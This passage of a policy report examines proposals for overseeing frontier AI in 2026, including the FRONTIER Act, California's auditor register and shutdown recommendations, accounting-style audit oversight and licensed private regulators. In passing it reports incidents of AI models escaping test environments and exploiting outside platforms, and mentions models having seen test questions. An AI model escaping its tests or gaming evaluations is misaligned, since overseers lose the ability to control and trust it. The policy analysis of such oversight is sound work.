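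Anthropic published a legislative proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, on the same day and promised to back it with substantial money. As Amodei summarises it, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in any of them. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights, hire people to try to break in, and report safety incidents promptly.

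Amodei's proposal would allow testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In both versions, the government keeps the power to stop a release. He would limit that power to the four named dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

The proposal marked a change of position. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too vague for good rules, so Anthropic had supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. He argued that by 2026 the dangers had become clear, above all after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much a model could do in cyberattacks. The rules would apply to Anthropic, which can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small rival could. A high threshold would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would still face the cost just as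 it became a serious competitor.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is fair, but compulsory inspection may still slow an industry down. Amodei himself complains about regulatory delays elsewhere in his essay. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, he notes, and he fears that the system will jam when AI produces many more candidates.

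An AI developer may release several models in a year, so a delay of even a few months would change its business. Aircraft are also easier to certify in some ways, because an airliner changes little after approval and engineers have learned what to test from decades of crash investigations. An AI developer can change its model every week, and testers still disagree about whether their methods work.

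Aviation oversight is also not purely public. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work because it has too few engineers. Boeing staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In its 2020 final report on the aircraft, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised this delegation and described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. An AI agency short of experts would be tempted to delegate in the same way, and its managers would come under similar pressure.

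### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a system in which the government supervises private auditors and keeps the power to call a halt in an emergency. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They introduced a revised version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, and would place developers in three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below.

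| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
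| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor would check whether a company had kept to its own safety framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough, which is harder. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate.

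Several provisions address problems in the voluntary arrangements. An IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. The company could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could see the full text and review any redaction that looked too broad. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment had no such outside review. Assessments would cover models a company uses only internally. Theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, unlike under New York's law.

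The thresholds leave gaps. A laboratory that had spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no annual audit, because the higher tiers also require revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold as technology changed but could not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Defying an order could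 cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on this ground. The bill would replace the improvised method of June 2026 with a procedure, at least where the government's reason was imminent catastrophe. The decision would still involve politics, because the Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet and would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. A technical assessment would be compulsory only if the Secretary had already published methods for making one.

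An IVO that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The department would need people who could tell a sound warning from a mistaken one, probably within days. This need seems the best argument for keeping expert testers in government even if private firms do the routine audits. Without them, the Secretary would have to choose between the IVO's judgment and the developer's. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on IVO licences, but its emergency procedure does not require the Secretary to consult them.

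Nat Purser, US policy director at Brundage's non-profit, AVERI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing rules and its narrower limits on state law, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed in a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill would apply to only a handful of companies and spare start-ups.

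The limits on state law remain contentious. The bill would bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing or incident reporting requirements on frontier developers to address catastrophic risk, and the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls displacing these laws a bold bet when the federal version might not survive review. It also points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that their June draft included. An employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

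The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had criticised a proposal that OpenAI published in June because it described its limits on state law in far more detail than its methods of measurement, its thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments. The FRONTIER Act is much more specific about thresholds and assessors, but it leaves the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments to regulations that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. If those regulations were weak, states would already have lost the power to set stronger rules.

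The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to two House committees, and on September 9 it was still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### California's proposals

Meanwhile, California has been moving towards stronger state powers. In September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked them to consider how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. In the same order, he told agencies to speed up work on AB 1405's register of auditors and on SB 813, under which the state will designate private verifiers.

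California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on November 18. It had consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies new ways of regulating AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The governor's announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

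Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would report more types of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

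This goes beyond the FRONTIER Act in some respects. The federal bill would allow the government to suspend a model only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, while California could limit a method of research before any particular model became dangerous. The announcement also refers to standards for all AI companies, not just the largest. If testing were compulsory for all of them, there would soon be too few qualified auditors, so the legislature would have to decide which companies they should test.

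California would leave regular testing to independent bodies, as the FRONTIER Act would, but the state would set the standards and have the power to stop a model. Its officials would therefore also need to be able to judge a warning quickly, and they would compete for staff with the federal government and the AI companies.

The recommendations have no legal force yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it as introduced, would probably block California's plan to require independent verification of frontier developers, because the bill reserves that subject to the federal government.

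## Who would oversee private auditors?

The FRONTIER Act and California's recommendations would both leave routine audits to private organisations. In most private audits, the company being audited chooses the auditor, negotiates the terms and pays the fee. An auditor that reports serious problems risks losing the next contract, and a company that expects trouble can look for a more lenient auditor. A flat fee does not remove this pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding.

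An unpaid auditor can still depend on a developer for access. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it cannot study the company's next internal model unless Anthropic grants it access.

The small number of potential clients also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15 percent, and that many may not hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other work.

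Many people qualified to do these audits own shares in AI companies, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives for who could pay the auditors: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, business customers in regulated sectors, or some mixture of these. They don't recommend one, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

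An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to hire an accurate auditor, because it wants to know how large those losses might be. This reason applies only to losses the policy covers. An insurer whose policy is capped at $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $200 million or $200 billion, and it loses nothing on harms the policy excludes. Insurers also compete for developers' business, and developers would find an insurer that used a lenient auditor easier to deal with.

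Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a fund, and a regulator or industry body would pay the auditors from it. The levy could be small, since one-tenth of one percent of revenue would raise $1 million from a developer with $1 billion in sales, about the minimum price of an audit at AAL-2. Running the system would be harder than funding it, because somebody would have to set fees, match auditors to developers and deal with poor work, and developers would lobby whoever did this.

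A pool achieves little if developers still pick their own auditors, because auditors would have to please developers to get work. If the regulator assigns the auditor instead, a developer has to reveal its secrets to a firm that it did not choose and that may also work for its rivals.

Business customers, such as banks and hospitals, would want to know whether the product they buy is reliable. They care less about a model that the developer uses only internally. Each would also prefer that somebody else pay for the audit, because they could all use its published conclusion.

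Some of the clearest evidence on assigning auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories usually hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

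The experiment changed all these things together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Repeating a measurement also works better for checking an auditor's readings of chimney smoke than for checking an auditor's judgement of a company's safety culture.

### Enron and the accounting model

The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accountancy firms in the world. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and the consulting meant that Andersen was checking work it had helped to design. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The conviction ended its work for listed companies, although the Supreme Court overturned it in 2005.

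Until 2002, American audit firms largely reviewed one another's work. That year, Congress replaced this arrangement by passing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, appoints its members and approves its rules. Most of its money comes from a fee that the law imposes on listed companies, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the auditors it inspects.

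A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. Its application names its clients, the fees they pay, and any legal or disciplinary proceedings against the firm. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. They read the working papers from a selection of finished audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

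The board publishes a report on each inspection, but criticism of a firm's quality controls stays private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. For serious violations, the board can fine a firm or an individual accountant, bar a person from the work, or cancel the firm's registration. The SEC can review these penalties.

The Act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it put a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. But listed companies still pay their own auditors, and the accounting model relies on supervision to contain that conflict of interest.

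### Did the inspections work?

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once the board began inspecting auditors. For each announcement of annual profits, they measured the surprise, which is the gap between actual earnings per share and analysts' median forecast. They also measured how far the share price moved over the three days around the announcement, adjusting for movements in the wider market. The size of the price response to a given surprise, called the earnings response coefficient, should rise when investors find the figures more believable, whether the news is good or bad.

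They compared American companies with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting. The coefficient rose by almost 20 percent for the American companies, so a surprise that had once moved a share price by 1 percent now moved it by nearly 1.2 percent. The increase became statistically significant after the board reported on its first limited inspections of the four largest firms, and it grew after full inspections began in 2004.

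Other parts of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act might have caused this, so Gipper and colleagues also looked at small audit firms, which the board first inspected at different times over three years. The coefficient also rose for these firms' clients as the firms were inspected. If investors were simply recovering from the scandal, one might expect the increase to be concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, but it was not.

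The study is good evidence that oversight changed what investors believed, but weaker evidence that audits became more accurate. It did not weigh the benefits against the costs, and it could not separate the effect of inspections from that of new standards and penalties. Two of its three authors had worked with the board, one as a research fellow and the other as an economic adviser.

Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, and found that the auditors open to inspection did better audits.

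*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that auditors harshly criticised the inspections as largely ineffective, and that earlier research had generally found little evidence that they improved audits in the United States. Its own results were more favourable. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions about its clients' controls.

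Brundage and colleagues write that the board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who paid too little attention to detail or followed procedures mechanically. They add that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, although much of the public assumes a clean audit rules it out.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, has had its inspection plans leaked. In the mid-2010s, board staff and former staff who had moved to KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG employees then revised the working papers for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body's inspection plans could leak in the same way if its staff moved to the audit firms.

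Such a body can also lose political support. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and hand its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

Brundage and colleagues still want a similar non-profit for AI. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people who understand frontier models. Governments would give final approval to its standards, and several of them would have the power to appoint and remove its directors, so that no single government could control it. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board's seats. The body might check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the conclusions. Farley and Lansang (2025), who also draw on financial auditing, similarly argue that the government should require AI audits and that professional auditors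 should carry them out under established standards and government oversight.

### California's register of auditors

California has chosen a lighter form of oversight. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, together with SB 813, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency and paying an annual fee.

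The law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a study like METR's, which estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It also probably wouldn't cover an audit done only to satisfy another state's law, such as the annual audit that Illinois now requires of major frontier developers.

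An auditor that registers has to give the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- its certifications and accreditations;
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

The agency will publish all of this, although the auditor may black out trade secrets in the procedure. A bank looking for an auditor could use the register to compare methods, but the register will not show how well any auditor has done its work.

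An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie, so the client may pay the auditor, as is usual. An auditor also may not check a system it helped design or operate. Doing so was one of Andersen's problems at Enron. The auditor must also tell the client what it did not assess and where it lacked access or evidence.

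Any member of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep these reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and it can pass them to other state agencies for enforcement. An audit firm cannot punish employees who report its violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection does not cover an employee of an AI developer who knows that the company misled its auditor.

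Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate after receiving a complaint and obtain the information it needs. It can remove an auditor from the register, but must first give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections like the accounting board's, so the agency could miss a bad audit unless somebody complained. The auditor and its client are best placed to notice a bad audit, but both may prefer to keep quiet.

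Licensed accountants still have to register, but the state treats them as meeting the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. It treats the content of their reports the same way, as long as the reports cover the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against accountants in good standing. This avoids two sets of rules for a profession that already has strict ones. But an accountant's licence is no evidence that its holder can tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and any further rules of conduct the agency adopts would apply to accountants only through the profession's standards.

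### What changed before the bill passed

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis, an earlier draft included two twelve-month employment bans meant to prevent collusion. Auditors could not take a job with a company within a year of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed them during the previous year. The final law, as published by CalMatters, narrows both bans.

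| Subject | 2025 draft | Law signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2029 |
| Joining the audited company | No job there for 12 months after the audit | No job there, and no negotiations for one, while taking part in the audit |
| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months only for people who had a material role in the subject of the audit |
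| Operating procedure | Detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether audits follow industry practice | Must name the standards used; the auditor may redact trade secrets |
| False statements | Explicit ban on knowingly misrepresenting something important in a report | No such ban; a general duty of objective and impartial judgement |
| Checking one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |
| Removal from the list | No procedure | Agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General |

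The first change to the employment rules matters most. An auditor can now start discussing a job with a developer days after finishing a report on it. AI developers pay very well, so the hope of such a job could influence an auditor even if nobody makes an offer. Sarbanes–Oxley is stricter for the most senior posts. It bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year.

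One argument for a short ban is that qualified auditors are already scarce, and some would refuse the work if it closed off their best alternative employers for a year. Brundage and colleagues accept that long waiting periods may not be practical in such a small field. As a compromise, they would let a developer's recent employees advise on a narrow technical question while someone else leads the audit. They also want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests, which AB 1405 does not require.

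The final law is stronger than the draft in other ways. It bans unregistered auditors from the market, requires audit teams to have the necessary skills and gives the agency power to investigate. Whether these powers deter anyone will depend on how many investigators the agency can afford, since registration fees may cover only the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

### A standing board instead of fixed standards

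AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". No appropriate standards exist for much of what an AI auditor might examine. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argued that writing more standards would be actively harmful, because auditors would face a growing number of inconsistent rules that nobody was responsible for updating. The revised version (2025) says only that current approaches can be harmful. Both versions propose a permanent board to keep revising AI audit methods and standards.

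Their main reason is that the audited system changes faster than a written standard can. Within about a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and became able to interpret and create images. A standard written for the original product would not have covered images.

New uses of existing models can be as disruptive as new models. Early auditors assumed that a model producing only text could not carry out a long plan. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to pursue goals in many steps. The model had not changed, and Manheim and colleagues point out that no internal audit had tested for this kind of use.

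Fixed tests can also become less informative once developers or their models have seen the questions. When safety work costs money, companies have a reason to get as close as they can to any numerical limit a standard sets, such as a maximum risk score.

Manheim and colleagues compare their board to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes American accounting rules and gives guidance on new kinds of transactions. An AI board would state broad principles, such as openness about how a developer trained a model, and add detailed rules that it could change quickly. It could set separate requirements for the model, the company and the use. A model that designs dental implants would face a stricter audit than one that designs objects for online games.

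They also argue that an audit report should mention any dangerous fault the auditor finds, even if the developer repairs it before release, because unreported repairs hide how often the developer gets things wrong. They think auditors should be suspicious of a company that has no record of catching its own safety failures, and that confidentiality agreements should be public so that readers know what the auditor cannot discuss. AB 1405 is less demanding, since it requires the auditor to explain the limits of an audit only to the client.

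Manheim and colleagues do not settle who would fund their proposed board, how it would choose its members, or whether it would accredit auditors as well as publish standards. They want AI companies to help create it, which would bring in expertise but also give the companies a say in the tests they will face. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board would not by itself prevent industry capture. If the board revises its criteria every few months, a company's results this year may also not be comparable with last year's.

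Mueller (2025) is more hopeful about standards. He acknowledges that they are not binding by themselves and that industry can capture them, but thinks good institutional design and government support could manage both problems. The two positions overlap, since a standing board with public backing is one form that such a design might take.

### How far the comparison with accounting holds

An accounting inspector can check in a file whether the auditor followed a known rule. Accountants also measure nearly everything in money. According to Communications of the ACM, explanations of how to do a financial audit are widely available, the company knows how to comply, and the auditor judges compliance by proofs that everyone understood in advance.

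AI auditing has few of these features. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group that opposed AB 1405, told the Senate committee in 2025 that the field lacked comprehensive auditing standards and enough resources to carry out audits. The group had an interest in avoiding compulsory audits, but Brundage and colleagues, who support such audits, also find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

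Even a request that seems simple, such as auditing a hiring tool for bias, can be ambiguous. Tech Policy Press' *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits Are Coming* notes that the US standards agency has identified more than 50 types of bias, and that reducing one may increase another. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and reach opposite verdicts, as happened with the COMPAS scores. An inspector who reviewed their files would have no rule for deciding which auditor was wrong.

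Accounting also began without settled rules. Congress required listed companies to publish audited accounts in the 1930s, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board did not start work until 1973. Audits and standards developed together, partly in response to scandals. An AI oversight body could also start before standards are settled, but it would have much less time, and a failure from which regulators learn what to check might do more damage than a bankruptcy.

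An oversight body could start with the parts of an audit that already resemble accounting. Its inspectors could check whether an auditor had the access it described, kept evidence for its conclusions, disclosed its financial ties and told readers what it had not examined. These checks would catch a careless or dishonest auditor, but not an honest one whose tests failed to reveal a dangerous ability. To find those failures, the body would need technical staff who could repeat the tests.

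California's agency can adopt regulations before the register opens in 2029, including extra rules on auditors' independence and competence. It could use them to restore a waiting period for auditors who want to take a job with a client. Routine inspections would probably need a new law, because AB 1405 makes the agency's power to investigate depend on a report of a violation.

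## Could the state license private bodies to set and check safety standards?

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards, but none exist for much of advanced AI. Some reformers therefore want the state to license private bodies to write safety standards and check that developers meet them. This would combine two jobs that are usually safer to keep separate, but supporters think competition and the threat of losing the licence would produce good standards faster than a government agency could.

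### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020) worked out the basic design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield was among the experts California consulted on its November 2026 recommendations.

Under their plan, the government decides which results it wants but not how to achieve them. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate. It then licenses several private regulators, either companies or non-profits, and each devises its own rules and tests. Every AI company in the field must hire one of these regulators and obey it, but can choose which one and switch later.

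A private regulator might require its clients' cars to send it driving data, which it would analyse with machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash. It could also fine a client or order an audit. The government tests each regulator's methods before licensing it and then keeps measuring the results. A regulator whose clients have too many accidents can lose its licence.

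Much of the case for this plan is about money and talent. Clark and Hadfield point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. If companies had to buy regulation, investors would have a reason to fund better ways of regulating, and safety researchers might leave AI companies to found regulatory start-ups. The government could also supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

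Clark and Hadfield want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence should set the level of protection. This works only if the government can measure protection. It can count car crashes because they are common, but if the danger is an AI-assisted pandemic, a lax regulator and a careful one might both go years without a recorded failure. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods itself, which is work it had hoped to delegate. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) accept that governments would need their own technical expertise and that the threat to withdraw a licence must be realistic.

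Another difficulty is that frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. The plan might suit AI tools for hospitals or banks better, because those markets have many more sellers and the tools' failures are easier to count.

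### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapted the idea to frontier developers and made it voluntary. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI, although the paper gives his own views.

Ball would have a legislature create a commission to license private governance bodies. A federal commission might include the head of the government's standards agency, the president's science adviser, and outside researchers appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would judge whether an applicant had the necessary technical skill and was independent of the AI industry. It could investigate the bodies it licensed, but would not have broad powers to write rules for them.

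Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. In return, certified developers would receive a safe harbor from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for an injury or loss) over harm caused by customers who misused their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's chatbot to cheat pensioners, the pensioners could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

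A developer would lose the safe harbor by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. A developer would also remain liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, because no customer would have misused the model. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Ball suggests legislators could also limit the safe harbor to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

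Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which the law does not hold responsible for crimes their customers commit. He also argues that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards, because judges and juries without technical knowledge would decide what counts as reasonable care. Injured people tend to sue whichever company has the most money, and only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims.

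The comparison with telephones is weak in one respect, because an AI developer, unlike a telephone company, trains its product to refuse dangerous requests and can do this well or badly. Under the safe harbor, a certified developer that was careless, but not grossly so, would owe nothing to the victims of misuse. Ball contrasts the waste in ordinary lawsuits with the federal vaccine injury programme, which delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to victims. That programme pays people who can no longer easily sue, but his proposal includes no compensation fund.

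He wants several bodies for three reasons. Competition should stop compliance from becoming steadily more expensive. Different bodies could try different methods, including AI agents that write tests and monitor developers. Some might also specialise. A body for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could set rules that would make little sense for a model that stays on its developer's computers.

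### Would developers choose the most lenient body?

The main objection is that competition could weaken the standards. Suppose two licensed bodies, Careful and Lenient, offer the same protection from lawsuits. The figures are invented.

| Yearly cost to a developer | Careful | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $3 million | $1 million |
| Income lost while tests delay releases | $20 million | $5 million |
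| Total | $23 million | $6 million |

A developer saves $17 million a year by choosing Lenient. If enough developers do so, Careful must relax its tests or close.

Ball's main safeguard is a shared penalty. If one of Lenient's clients caused a major harm that Lenient should have prevented, the commission could revoke Lenient's licence, and every developer Lenient had certified would lose its safe harbor. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

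Whether this works depends on how likely and how costly revocation is. If the safe harbor is worth $200 million a year to the developer, and revocation would remove it for a year, the developer should choose Careful once the yearly chance of revocation exceeds 8.5 percent. The real chance could be much lower, because Ball intends the commission to revoke licences only for serious misconduct. The developer might also find another body quickly. If it could move to Careful within a month, it would lose about $17 million in protection, so even certain revocation would barely cancel the saving.

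The penalty would be far larger if developers also lost their protection for harms that had already happened. Ball's outline leaves open whether they would. But then a developer that had done nothing wrong might face enormous claims because of a competitor's accident. The commission would also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry, since this would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once. The threat of revocation is therefore weakest against the body with the most clients, which in this example is Lenient.

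The commission would also audit each body periodically before renewing its licence. These audits are the more promising safeguard because they could reveal lax work before anyone was hurt, but the commission would need staff who could repeat some of the body's tests.

The government could also pay private regulators in a way that rewards careful work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which regulators and companies gradually copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. Companies see its decision and then choose whether to develop AI safely. In the cases that matter most, companies develop AI safely only if their regulator has invested.

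A simple version of the model shows why the form of payment matters. Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1 unit per client and the government pays 2.

- **The government pays every regulator.** A careful one keeps 1 unit and a lax one keeps 2, so being lax pays better.
- **The government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught.** The careful regulator's clients all behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. The lax regulator also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing and breaks even.
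- **The government pays every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour.** The careful regulator keeps 1 unit and the lax one gets nothing.

Bova and colleagues recommend the last rule, which they call "Vigilant Incentives". They warn that bounties would undermine the market despite looking efficient, because a regulator that deterred bad conduct would earn nothing. Very generous payments could also cause over-regulation, slowing companies down when the risk was low.

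The recommended rule depends on the government finding out what a regulator missed, so the government would still need its own testers. The model also matches each company with a regulator instead of letting the company choose, so it shows how to reward effort but offers little guidance on how to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Clark and Hadfield treat them as a warning. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1930s, the US government began to rely on the ratings, for example by barring banks from buying bonds rated speculative. From 1973, the SEC, the stock market regulator, used ratings from a few recognised agencies to decide how much cash brokers had to hold.

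During the 1970s, credit rating agencies began to charge borrowers instead of investors, so a borrower that needed a good rating to sell its bonds was paying the company that issued it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave a bond issue from Orange County, California, their highest rating a few months before the county filed for bankruptcy in 1994. In the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies abruptly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from AAA, the top grade, to junk.

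Competition did not prevent this, and it may have made ratings worse. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2019 study by Baghai and Becker of Standard & Poor's, which had to withdraw some ratings because of errors. The agency recovered from the damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Critics fear similar behaviour from licensed AI bodies.

Government oversight was also very weak. The SEC recognised the agencies without supervising them directly, and it shielded them from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power but barred it from regulating how the agencies reached their ratings. So many financial rules came to depend on the ratings that a threat to withdraw recognition was hard to believe. This history is evidence of what can happen when borrowers pay for ratings and supervision is weak, but how well a strictly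 supervised market would work remains an open question.

An international programme for medical devices is more encouraging. Manufacturers can buy one audit from an approved private organisation, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the result. Officials attend some audits to check the auditors' work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018.

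That growth shows that manufacturers liked the programme, which saved them from repeated audits, but not that it made devices safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge. In this programme, the governments decide which standards apply, so an auditor cannot attract clients by writing easier ones. Auditors can still check the standards less strictly, so officials monitor them.

England and Wales have gone further with lawyers. Under a 2007 law, a public board approves the organisations that regulate lawyers and can seek to cancel their approval. Most lawyers previously answered to their own professional bodies, which had to separate regulation from lobbying before they could take part. Nine regulators had approval when Clark and Hadfield wrote. This is the nearest working example of their design. But a bad lawyer usually harms one client at a time, so the board can learn from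 complaints, while an AI regulator could not learn this way after a catastrophe.

### How California's SB 813 changed

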